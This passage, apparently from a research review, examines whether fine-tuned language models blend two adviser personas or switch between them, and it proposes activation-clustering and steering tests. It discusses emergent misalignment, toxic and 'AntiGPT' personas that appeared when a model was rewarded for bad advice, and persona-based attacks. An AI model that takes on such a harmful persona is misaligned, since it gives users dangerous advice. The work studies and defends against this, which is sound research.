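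Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found a similar problem with days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the seven days form a loop. When they moved an activation around the loop from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved activations along straight lines instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

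Xu and colleagues likewise got more coherent characters from curved paths between personas than from straight ones. An intermediate character may therefore lie well away from the straight line between two personas. If an activation lies on that line, uncertainty between the two personas is a plausible explanation.

### Belief as a position on a line

A belief state is a model's internal probability distribution over hidden causes of the text, such as who is speaking. With two personas, it can be described by a single number b, the probability that the speaker is the cautious adviser. Each belief state is a point on a line from 0 (certainly reckless) to 1 (certainly cautious). Each new token moves the point towards one end or the other, which is how a response from a mixture settles into one persona. With three personas, the possible belief states fill a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

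The prediction for a single token can be the same whether b is 0.5 or the model has one intermediate character, so it can't distinguish the two. A longer response can, because b changes as the response grows, while a blended adviser keeps the same character.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) first showed that transformers can represent belief states in this geometric form. They trained a small transformer on strings of the letters A, B and C from a process with three hidden states. After each letter, an ideal reader's belief is an exact probability for each hidden state. Plotted as points in a triangle, these beliefs form a fractal. A linear formula applied to the network's 64-number activations reproduced the fractal.

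When the researchers fitted the formula to only 20% of the data, it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation, the formula placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't create the fractal by itself.

In another process, different beliefs often led to the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The final layer didn't preserve these beliefs, so the researchers had to combine activations from all layers to recover them. If both advisers would begin with "That depends", we might similarly be unable to tell from the final layer which one is more likely to be speaking.

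### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested the idea on text closer to ordinary language. A pre-trained teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, generated the text. At each token, Jerpelea pushed the teacher's activations along one of eight unrelated directions, gently enough that the text still looked natural. The direction in use was the hidden state.

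The eight states formed a ring. At each token, the state had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so each state lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a student model with 110 million parameters from scratch on the text alone.

For comparison, Jerpelea calculated the beliefs of an ideal observer that has the ring's transition probabilities and the teacher's token probabilities in every state. The calculation is exact because earlier pushes could affect later tokens only through the visible text. Even the ideal observer's most probable state was correct only 76.2% of the time.

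Jerpelea then fitted a linear probe that predicts the ideal observer's beliefs from the student's activations. At the best layer, the probe explained 49% of the variation in the beliefs (R² = 0.49) and identified the correct state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

A control student trained on the teacher's ordinary text had a low R², but its activations still predicted the state better than chance. The eight directions also occur in normal language, so some of this ability does not depend on a planted variable. Another control, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability, had an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents and identified the correct state about 52% of the time.

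Most of the result therefore doesn't depend on learning the ring, because a model can do well by accumulating evidence about the current state. The main student and the random-jump control performed equally well before the first change of state in each document, when the ring gives no useful information. A persona normally lasts for a whole response, so accumulating evidence is more relevant than learning the ring to telling two advisers apart.

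Jerpelea also tested whether the student arranged the eight states themselves in a ring. The average activations for the states formed a ring in exactly the right order, but this was misleading. Just after a change from state 2 to state 3, for example, the activations may still carry traces of state 2. The average for each state therefore includes traces of the neighbouring states, which is enough to produce a ring.

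When Jerpelea averaged only the tokens before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. Using a more specific search, Jerpelea found a weaker ring, which accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages. The true order fitted better than all 2,519 alternatives, and neither control showed this pattern. The evidence is correlational, since Jerpelea didn't alter the student's activations to see whether its predictions changed.

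The same averaging error could make two personas look blended. Suppose a model sometimes switches between the cautious and reckless advisers within a response, and a quarter of the activations averaged for the reckless adviser reflect the cautious one. The reckless average would then lie a quarter of the way towards the cautious average, even if the model never wrote as a character in between.

### Reading personas as weighted combinations

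Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied beliefs about personas through a model's answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make statements associated with personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Before each question, they supplied up to 128 examples answered as the persona would answer them. In some tests they also added a persona vector to the activations. This formula described the results:

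log odds of the persona = a m + b₀ + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the persona vector. The constant b₀ sets the starting odds, and a, γ and α control how much the vector and the examples matter. Each additional example has less effect than the one before. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with results not used to fit it.

On this account, adding a persona vector changes the odds of the persona instead of making the character slightly more extreme. As the log odds rise steadily, the probability rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Log odds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%.

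However, yes-or-no answers can't show that the model is choosing between two personas. A single character who agrees with half of the statements would also answer "yes" 50% of the time. If one trait grew steadily stronger and the model answered "yes" above a cutoff, the curve would look much the same.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the belief in the activations. They first trained small transformers on sequences whose true sources they knew. In the middle layers, an activation h after t tokens was approximately:

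h ≈ μₜ + Σ βₖ θₖ + ν

Here μₜ is the average activation at that position, ν depends on the latest token, and θₖ is a vector for source k. The coefficients βₖ sum to 1. As a sequence grew, these coefficients closely followed the exact probabilities of the sources.

The researchers then replaced the coefficients with random ones. In one experiment, the average divergence between the network's predictions and the corresponding mixture's fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the vectors to the wrong sources, the divergence fell only to between 0.14 and 0.20. In these networks, moving an activation halfway between two sources therefore makes the network predict the average of the two.

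For personas, Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements, followed by "Another statement about myself:". They expressed the activation at the end of this line as a combination of three persona vectors. These are the results when all the statements came from the psychopathy persona:

| Statements | Psychopathy | Interest in science | Agreeableness | Variation explained |
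|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 72% |

The psychopathy coefficient rises towards 1, as it should if it represents a belief. But the equal values in the first row follow from the method, and the coefficients aren't strictly probabilities, because one is slightly negative. The three vectors also explain little of the variation until the list of statements is long. With 16 statements, 84% of the variation lies in other directions.

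Lists of 32 statements that mixed psychopathy with interest in science are the closest match to a halfway activation. The psychopathy coefficient rose almost in proportion to the share of psychopathic statements, with a correlation of 0.985. A belief about which persona a single speaker has should not rise in proportion. If each statement is three times as likely from its own persona as from the other, a list with 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones favours the psychopath by about 43 million to 1 (3¹⁶), so the belief should be almost exactly 1 rather than near 0.75, the share of psychopathic statements.

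The model might instead predict that the next statement will come from either persona, in the same proportions as before. It might also have inferred a single speaker with both traits, since a psychopath can be interested in science. More simply, the activation might summarise the statements so far without representing either kind of speaker. Yan and colleagues note that one attention layer could compute such a summary, and in a Qwen model the pattern was already clear after the first layer.

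Yan and colleagues also repeated the test with the earlier study's yes-or-no questions. The coefficient correlated at 0.92 with the model's tendency to answer as the persona would. In the last layer, however, the activations separated by whether the model was about to answer "yes" or "no", so a middle layer is a better place to look for a persona. They have not yet tested whether changing the persona coefficients changes what the model writes.

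### Following the activation through a response

Belief and blending make different predictions about how the activation changes as a response grows. A tester could draw 100 responses to one prompt at temperature 1 and measure each token's position between the two personas:

sₜ = (hₜ − m_R) · (m_C − m_R) / |m_C − m_R|²

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and m_C and m_R are the average activations for the cautious and the reckless adviser. The score is 1 at the cautious average and 0 at the reckless one. In the ideal case, the outcomes look like this:

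| Outcome | Score at the end of the prompt | Score late in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic switching, equal weights | Near 0.5 | Near 0 in half of the samples, near 1 in the others |
| Cue-driven switching | Near 0 or 1, depending on the prompt | Near the same end |
| Blending | Between the two | Between the two |
| Change within a response | Near one end | Near the other end |
| Displacement | Near the same end on every prompt | Near the same end |

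At the end of the prompt, the score is the same in every sample because the model has processed the same text. Scores can differ between samples only after the first random token.

The tester has to plot each sample separately, because an average can hide switching. If a model starts at 0.3 and follows the ideal rule for updating beliefs, about 30% of its responses end near 1 and the others near 0. The average across responses stays at 0.3 throughout, as it would if every response were a blend that stayed at 0.3.

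Generating new continuations of a response would show whether the score measures a belief. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) studied how the likelihood of GPT-3.5's possible answers changed as it generated each token, and found single tokens after which one answer suddenly became very likely. A tester could stop a response wherever the score is 0.7 and generate many continuations. If the score measures a belief, about 70% should be fully cautious and the rest fully reckless. If it describes a blended character, nearly all should be moderately cautious.

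A tester could also move the activation at the last token of the prompt to the halfway point and then let the model write without further changes. The responses should be a mix of cautious and reckless ones if the halfway point represents a belief split between the two personas, and moderate if it represents an intermediate character. Xu and colleagues instead kept pushing the activations while the model wrote. If their straight midpoint represented an even belief, this would have stopped the model from settling on one persona, which could explain why the response to public criticism included "both" appreciating it and challenging it.

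### What could mislead the test

Personas that share most of their traits are hard to tell apart. Their average activations are close together, so ordinary variation between tokens can hide any movement between them. Each token also provides little evidence about which persona is speaking. Jerpelea's hidden states supplied only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, which multiplies the odds by 1.05 to 1.11. At that rate, going from 50% to 95% certainty takes about 30 to 60 tokens. A short response could end before the model settles on a persona, and so look like a blend.

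Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this test in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*. They compared the activations of four models with eight persona vectors, such as a planner and a verifier, at every token of the models' reasoning. The vectors overlapped so much that they amounted to about two to four independent directions. In two of the models, the vectors matched the persona visible in the text no better than a guess based on how common each persona was. Random directions also predicted whether the final answer was correct about as well as the persona vectors did, so a tester should check that random directions don't show the same separation between samples.

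A direction's meaning can also change as the text gets longer. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After a conversation about the model's consciousness, true and false answers on that subject had swapped sides, while answers to general science questions mostly stayed in place. The tester should therefore calculate the two persona averages separately for early and late parts of a response.

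Lampinen and colleagues saw similar changes when the model only processed a conversation that another model had written. Activations could likewise move towards the cautious end because of cautious words already in the text. To check this, the tester can run the same responses through the original model. If its activations move in the same way, the movement is weak evidence about what fine-tuning changed.

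Changes of subject could move the activation too. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that networks represent beliefs about independent features along perpendicular directions. On that account, a change of subject wouldn't affect the persona score if subject and persona were independent. But they aren't independent if, for example, the reckless adviser wrote all the training answers about boats.

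With only two personas, a line of beliefs has the same shape as an ordinary trait that varies in strength. For this reason, Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, excluded two-ended shapes when searching Gemma-2-9B for belief states and looked only for triangles and larger shapes. Even a triangle can be accidental, because several features that respond to different contexts can form one without representing a mixture. Levinson therefore tested whether position inside each shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidates passed at least one version of the test and none of the three random controls did, which Levinson considers preliminary evidence. A model fine-tuned on three advisers would allow the same check for personas.

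The clearest evidence for belief states comes from small networks trained from scratch on data with a known hidden source. Evidence from large pre-trained models is harder to interpret. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) had a model rate how happy or sad a story was, from 0 to 10, after each sentence. Linear probes predicted these ratings well from the activations. But each rating was a probability-weighted average, so a 5 could mean either a mildly sad story or uncertainty between a happy one and a sad one.

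Fine-tuning might also produce switching without such a line. The large models in these studies inferred a persona or an emotion from text in the prompt, but a model fine-tuned on two advisers may be given a question with no evidence about who is speaking. The odds of each adviser would then have to come from the model's weights, and a short fine-tuning run might change the first few words of a response without forming a separate representation of the speaker.

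A model fine-tuned only on moderately careful advice would show whether the test works, because it has an intermediate character. Its score should stay between the two advisers' scores in every sample. If it moves to either adviser's score, the test can't distinguish blending from switching.

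## Can clustering a model's activations tell blending from switching?

Clustering looks for groups among a model's activations, so a tester doesn't need to know in advance where each persona lies, as they would to follow an activation through a response. Over many responses to one prompt, the activations should form two clusters if the model switches at random between two advisers, and one if it blends them. No published study appears to have tried this on a model fine-tuned on a mixture of personas. Researchers have mostly looked for directions that distinguish personas and tested whether those directions affect behaviour.

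### How researchers extract persona vectors

A persona vector is usually the difference between two averages. For the two advisers, the formula is:

d = (1/n_C) Σ h̄ᵢ − (1/n_R) Σ h̄ⱼ

For each response, h̄ is the activation at a chosen layer, averaged over the response's tokens. The first sum covers n_C cautious responses and the second covers n_R reckless ones, so d points from the reckless average to the cautious average.

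*The Assistant Axis* extracted vectors for 275 characters, including a reviewer and a ghost. The researchers wrote five prompts for each character and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per character. A language model judged whether each response played the character, and the researchers averaged the activations of those that did to get the character's vector. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the characters' vectors, so it points from role-play towards the default assistant.

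An average can locate a persona but doesn't show how its individual responses are spread out. Any split of the responses gives two groups with different averages, even if the responses form a single cluster. Cutting a bell curve at its centre gives two halves whose averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, extracted vectors for deceptive and honest characters from Llama 3.2 3B. The two types formed separate groups, with the default assistant near the honest ones. But each vector was the average for a whole character, so the result doesn't show whether one model's responses to a prompt would separate similarly. The paper's five sycophancy datasets also fell into two clusters, and probes trained on a dataset in one cluster worked poorly on datasets in the other. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether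 such clusters reflect distinct personas in the model or come from the way they built their axis.

### Choosing the token and the layer

Every sample of a prompt has the same activation at the prompt's last token, so clustering those activations can't reveal stochastic switching. Detecting it requires activations from the responses. Across different prompts, however, last-token activations could form clusters that reveal cue-driven switching.

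*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* used both kinds of activation. The researchers calculated a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of responses, each with an aligned and a misaligned response to the same prompt. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activation at the last prompt token along this direction. At the layer they chose, the activation moved towards misalignment on all ten validation prompts in each of three models. This gives only one measurement per prompt, so it can't show how responses to the same prompt differ.

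The pairs are more informative about switching. A model trained on bad medical advice wrote both answers in every pair, so the prompt alone didn't determine whether its answer would be harmful. This is evidence against the model switching personas purely in response to cues in those prompts. But the researchers selected clear examples of each kind, so the pairs don't show how many answers fell in between.

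A model's activations during a response depend only on the prompt and the text so far, so identical responses to the same prompt have identical activations. Clustering therefore can't detect a choice of persona that leaves no trace in the text. But it might show that the model distinguishes two speakers before a reader could, for instance after the first ten words.

Averaging activations over a whole response reduces noise, but it can make a switch of persona partway through look like a blend, as a single caution score can. The tester should cluster separate passages as well as whole responses.

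The choice of layer also matters. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant, four role-play personas and characters in stories. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and filtered out features that were rare, general or tied to the exact wording of the prompt. At the last token before the response, this left 18 features in an early layer, 83 in a middle layer and 90 in a later one. Features for tone and for concepts such as teaching were also scarce in the early layer, so it may be a poor place to look for personas.

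Danilov and colleagues found that role-play personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant and added others. Two personas in one model may therefore have largely similar activations, so a tester may need to focus on the features that differ.

### Removing the effect of topic

Much of the variation in activations has little to do with persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, the main directions that distinguish characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation between ordinary chat responses. The researchers think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. If a tester clusters responses to many prompts, the largest groups may correspond to subjects such as cooking and law.

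Even activations selected for their link to personality can cluster by topic. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B that responded differently to opposite personality prompts, such as introverted and extraverted ones. They divided their questions into 30 topics and identified these neurons separately for each topic. On a graph of the two main directions of variation, the most distant topics within one personality trait were about as far apart as different traits.

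They then plotted each question from four topics within one trait, with 1,200 questions per topic. The questions clustered by topic, even though each topic included both ends of the trait, so it would have been wrong to assume that each cluster was a persona.

Wei and colleagues' method probably exaggerates the separation between topics. For each topic, they set every neuron not selected for that topic to zero, which makes the topics look more different than they are. They then plotted the questions using linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate labelled groups, so we should expect some separation between the clusters. The results are still a good reason to control for topic.

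The simplest control is to use many responses to one prompt. If the tester has to combine prompts, subtracting each prompt's average activation removes the effect of its topic but can also remove the effect of the persona. For example, if the reckless adviser always answers questions about boats and the cautious adviser always answers questions about gardens, the prompt averages contain the whole difference between the advisers, and subtracting them leaves a single cluster.

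This subtraction can also blur stochastic switching. If the reckless adviser is at 0 and the cautious one at 1, then on a prompt where each has a weight of 0.5, their responses are at −0.5 and 0.5 after subtraction. On a prompt where the cautious adviser has a weight of 0.9, they are at −0.9 and 0.1. Pooling the two prompts therefore spreads each adviser's responses over two positions.

A better baseline is the original model's average activation for the same prompt, since that model hasn't learned the advisers from the fine-tuning data. The choice of activations and baseline determines what two clusters could mean:

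| Activations | Baseline to subtract | What two clusters could indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Many responses to one prompt | None needed | Stochastic switching |
| Last prompt token, many prompts | Original model on the same prompt | Cue-driven switching |
| Responses to many prompts | Original model's average on the same prompt | Stochastic switching if prompts appear in both clusters, cue-driven switching if each appears in only one |

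The last row matters because prompts strongly influence persona. *The Assistant Axis* tested how well the meaning of the user's latest message predicts a response's position on the axis. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Requests for practical help kept the models near the default assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. This could be cue-driven switching or one character that adapts to the conversation.

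### Comparing one cluster with two

A clustering program set to produce two groups will divide any data into two, so the tester has to check whether two clusters describe the data better than one. This check uses the same held-out comparison as for caution scores.

Activations have thousands of dimensions, which can make clusters hard to detect from the distances between responses. Suppose an activation has 5,120 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a persona, and the two personas' averages are 6 units apart in one direction. Two responses from the same persona are typically about 101.2 units apart, and two from different personas about 101.4. The clusters would be obvious along that direction but very hard to see in the overall distances.

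The tester should therefore first reduce the activations to a few directions. One should be the difference between the two advisers' average activations. The others could be the directions in which activations vary most across responses, since an intermediate character may not lie on the straight line between two personas.

These directions must be tested on different responses from the ones used to choose them. With 200 responses and 5,120 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even groups assigned by coin toss. Such a direction would fail on new responses.

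If two clusters fit better than one, the tester still has to find out what distinguishes them, since one might contain numbered lists and the other ordinary paragraphs. A judge who can't see the activations should label the persona in each response, so that the tester can compare the labels with the clusters. High agreement isn't enough if one persona is rare. If 95% of responses are cautious, putting every response in one cluster would match the judge's labels 95% of the time.

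Some models also name a persona in their reasoning. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect advice, its reasoning referred more often to characters other than ChatGPT, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy" persona. These references would provide labels for individual responses that don't depend on the clustering, although a model can also act as a persona without naming it.

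### Reference models

A single cluster doesn't prove blending, because the model also produces one cluster if one persona has displaced the other. Two clusters may also occur in a model with only one persona, for example if it sometimes asks a question before giving advice. The tester needs three reference models, trained on the cautious adviser alone, on the reckless adviser alone, and on an adviser who is consistently moderate. The moderate model shows where the activations of a true intermediate character lie and whether its responses form one cluster.

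The reference models should use the same fine-tuning method as the mixed model. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. When they trained a low-rank adapter, 3.4% of the model's responses to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all of its weights. The adapter also shifted the activations used to define the misalignment direction towards misalignment, while full training shifted them the opposite way.

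Fine-tuning also causes changes that have nothing to do with the persona in the data. Drake and Eberstadt found that training the instruction-following version of the model on code moved its activations back towards those of the pre-trained model. The movement was about as well aligned with that direction for secure code as for insecure code. Similarly, narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's persona vectors together in roughly one direction, even if the training is harmless. The default assistant's vector seems to shift further than the others in more misaligned models, but the evidence comes from only a few models. Since each persona vector is an average, we can't tell from these shifts whether the assistant is blended or sometimes switches.

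If each model has its own shift, their activations aren't directly comparable. The tester can avoid this problem by having the mixed model read the reference models' responses. A transformer computes the same activations for a given prompt and response whether it is writing the response or reading it, so the tester can compare all the responses in the mixed model's activation space. If the mixed model's own responses fall into the same two groups as the single-persona models' responses, with the moderate model's responses in between, switching is likely. If the mixed model's responses overlap with the moderate model's, blending is more likely.

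### Misaligned and helpful features

Wang and colleagues found their toxic persona direction by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 2.1 million features. They averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens in 44 test prompts, subtracted the original model's averages from the fine-tuned model's, and selected 1,000 features that had increased a lot. The ten that controlled misalignment most strongly included the toxic persona and several features for sarcasm, such as one for satirical bad advice.

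The change in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. But each data point was a model, so the comparison doesn't show that one model's responses form two clusters.

Training on obviously wrong advice tended to increase the activation of the sarcasm features, and training on subtly wrong advice increased that of a feature for understatement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice were also more likely to give absurd answers. A tester may therefore find more than one harmful cluster, or a single harmful character that combines several of these features.

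Wang and colleagues also varied the share of incorrect examples in datasets of 6,000. Misaligned behaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice was incorrect, but for code it appeared only at 75%. In both cases, the toxic persona feature rose substantially when 5% of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

If the increase at 5% came from a few responses by a fully toxic persona, some of those responses should have been misaligned. The zero score therefore suggests a small change in many responses, which is closer to a partial blend. But the test may have had too few samples to catch a very rare persona. The feature could also represent a slightly higher probability of a toxic speaker, without any change in most responses. Measuring the feature in each response would help separate these explanations.

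OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the activation of other features, many of them associated with giving answers, explanations or advice. The one that fell most was especially active at the marker that begins each assistant response. When the researchers increased it again, misalignment and incoherence both fell below 1% in all of their misaligned models. Reducing the helpful features in the original model could cause misalignment only to a limited extent, whereas increasing the toxic persona feature caused it readily.

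These results are also averages. Suppose both features range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5 over many responses to the same prompt. If the model switches, the toxic feature should be high and the assistant feature low in half of the responses, and the reverse in the other half. If it is a halfway blend, both features should be near 0.5 in every response. The features would therefore have a strong negative correlation under switching, but not necessarily under blending. The researchers could test this by analysing the model's responses individually, much like checking whether a persona's traits occur together in its text.

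### A shared persona subspace

A persona may require several directions instead of one. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) extracted a set of such directions, called a subspace, from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote a response under a neutral prompt and then read it twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The response was the same both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

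Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and found that the subspaces overlapped by 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008. The shared persona subspace overlapped by only 0.182 with a subspace for writing style and 0.097 with one for topic. It is therefore a better starting point for clustering than the full activations, although it still contains some information about style.

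Fine-tuning the model on bad advice made 27.7% of its responses misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. But removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice.

Nadaf reports averages, but two of them together limit what individual responses could have scored. The misaligned model had a mean alignment score of 34.0, and a response had to score below 30 to count as misaligned. Even if every misaligned response had scored 0, the others would have averaged only about 47, compared with about 93 for responses from the model trained without the persona subspace.

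The misaligned model therefore wasn't simply alternating between a harmful persona that scored below 30 and an assistant that scored about 93. Many of its responses must have scored in between. Incoherent responses, which the misalignment rate excludes, might account for some of the low scores, but mean coherence was 85.9 out of 100. A harmful character with scores on both sides of 30 would fit these averages well. Nadaf also notes that the judge used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly depended on how often it chose one particular score.

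The model gave no misaligned answers on 25 of the 83 groups of questions, but on some others nearly half its answers were misaligned. This variation could result from cue-dependent weights, or from one harmful character whose answers are worse on some subjects.

### Transplanting a direction

Drake and Eberstadt calculated their direction by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activation over aligned responses from its average over misaligned ones. They then added the direction to the activations of another model that shared only the first model's pre-training. Averaged over three training runs, 2.83% of the second model's responses were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction of the same length. The second model hadn't undergone the same harmful training, so the direction must have acted on something that model had already learned.

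They also built a persona vector without using any data from misaligned models. It overlapped only modestly with the direction from the fine-tuned model but had a stronger effect on the unmodified instruction-following model. At one strength, the persona vector made 11.5% of responses misaligned, while the direction from the fine-tuned model produced no misaligned responses in 800. Two vectors for the same kind of persona can therefore have quite different effects, so a tester shouldn't rely on only one.

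The two studies differ on how much harmful personas have in common. Nadaf found that fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports advice shifted activations in nearly the same direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from models trained on those three subjects and on code, after rescaling the activations so that ordinary variation was equal in every direction. Rescaling reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04, and the largest remaining similarity was 0.27, between code and medicine. Much of the apparent similarity between persona directions may therefore come from the general shape of activation space.

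Drake and Eberstadt label individual responses, but their results are mostly misalignment rates and average shifts, which don't distinguish a growing weight on a harmful persona from a single character becoming more harmful. Nadaf's experiments are ambiguous in the same way. Adding the persona subspace to the untouched model at increasing strengths raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%.

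### Activations from individual responses

Weckauff and colleagues came closest to collecting the data needed for clustering. They recorded an average activation for each response from their six misaligned models and trained linear probes to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones. Given a random response of each kind, a probe scored the harmful one higher between 75% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 50% by chance.

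This accuracy doesn't show that the responses form two clusters. Suppose harmfulness follows a bell curve, the tester labels the upper half harmful, and the activations correlate with harmfulness at 0.8. A probe would then rank a random harmful response above a random harmless one about 88% of the time, although there is only one cluster. Weckauff and colleagues didn't compare one cluster with two. Their judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and they counted any response that scored at least 3 as harmful, which grouped moderately harmful responses with severe ones.

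The probes could also have learned to recognize topics, because the test data covered stereotypes, dangerous advice and other sensitive subjects, and some of these may produce harmful answers more often than others. Weckauff and colleagues balanced the number of harmful and harmless responses in each part of the data, but they don't describe keeping topics separate. A stricter test would train a probe on some questions and test it on others.

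The models' activations give some evidence about whether traits belong to one persona. The direction for harmful answers was nearly at right angles to the direction for describing oneself as misaligned, even in the models that did both. If both behaviours came from a single malicious persona, we might expect the directions to overlap. However, the model gave ordinary answers in one task and assessed itself in the other, so differences between the tasks could have hidden a shared persona.

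### Does a cluster cause the behaviour?

A cluster may reflect only what a response says, without affecting what comes next. To check this, a tester could stop several reckless responses after 20 tokens, move their activations from the reckless cluster to the cautious one, and let the model continue. If the clusters represent personas that control the response, the model should become cautious in several ways at once. In the roof example, it should recommend both a safety harness and a professional roofer more often. Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction should have little effect.

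Patching is a more specific test, in which researchers replace part of one model's computation with the corresponding part from another. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, they replaced the output of five attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, with output from the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned before | After replacing the selected heads | After replacing random heads |
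|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. The experiment used only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each, but it is good evidence that these heads help cause misalignment. It doesn't show whether they select a harmful persona or make a single character more harmful. To find out, researchers would have to patch individual responses from different clusters and look at the distribution of the results.

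Removing a direction from a finished model usually leaves some of the behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from about 21% to 10% by removing a model's own direction, while removing a random one had no such effect. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from an already misaligned model, and 64% of the misalignment remained. So even two clear clusters along one of these directions might explain only part of the difference between harmful and harmless responses.

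Interventions during training are harder to interpret, because the model can adapt to them. Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing the subspace throughout training. Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from the misalignment direction while training on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller model. A test of whether clusters control a model's responses should therefore use the finished model.

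One method from *The Assistant Axis* could help distinguish blending from switching. Activation capping changes an activation h only if it falls too far from the default assistant:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, and h · v is the activation's position along it. If this position is below the threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. The researchers applied this at several layers and reduced harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

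For the two advisers, v would point from the reckless average to the cautious one, and τ would be near the bottom of the cautious adviser's normal range. In a model that switches, capping should change the reckless responses and leave most of the cautious ones alone. In a model that blends the advisers, nearly every response should fall below τ and become more cautious. The tester could generate responses with and without capping, using the same random seeds, and count how many change.
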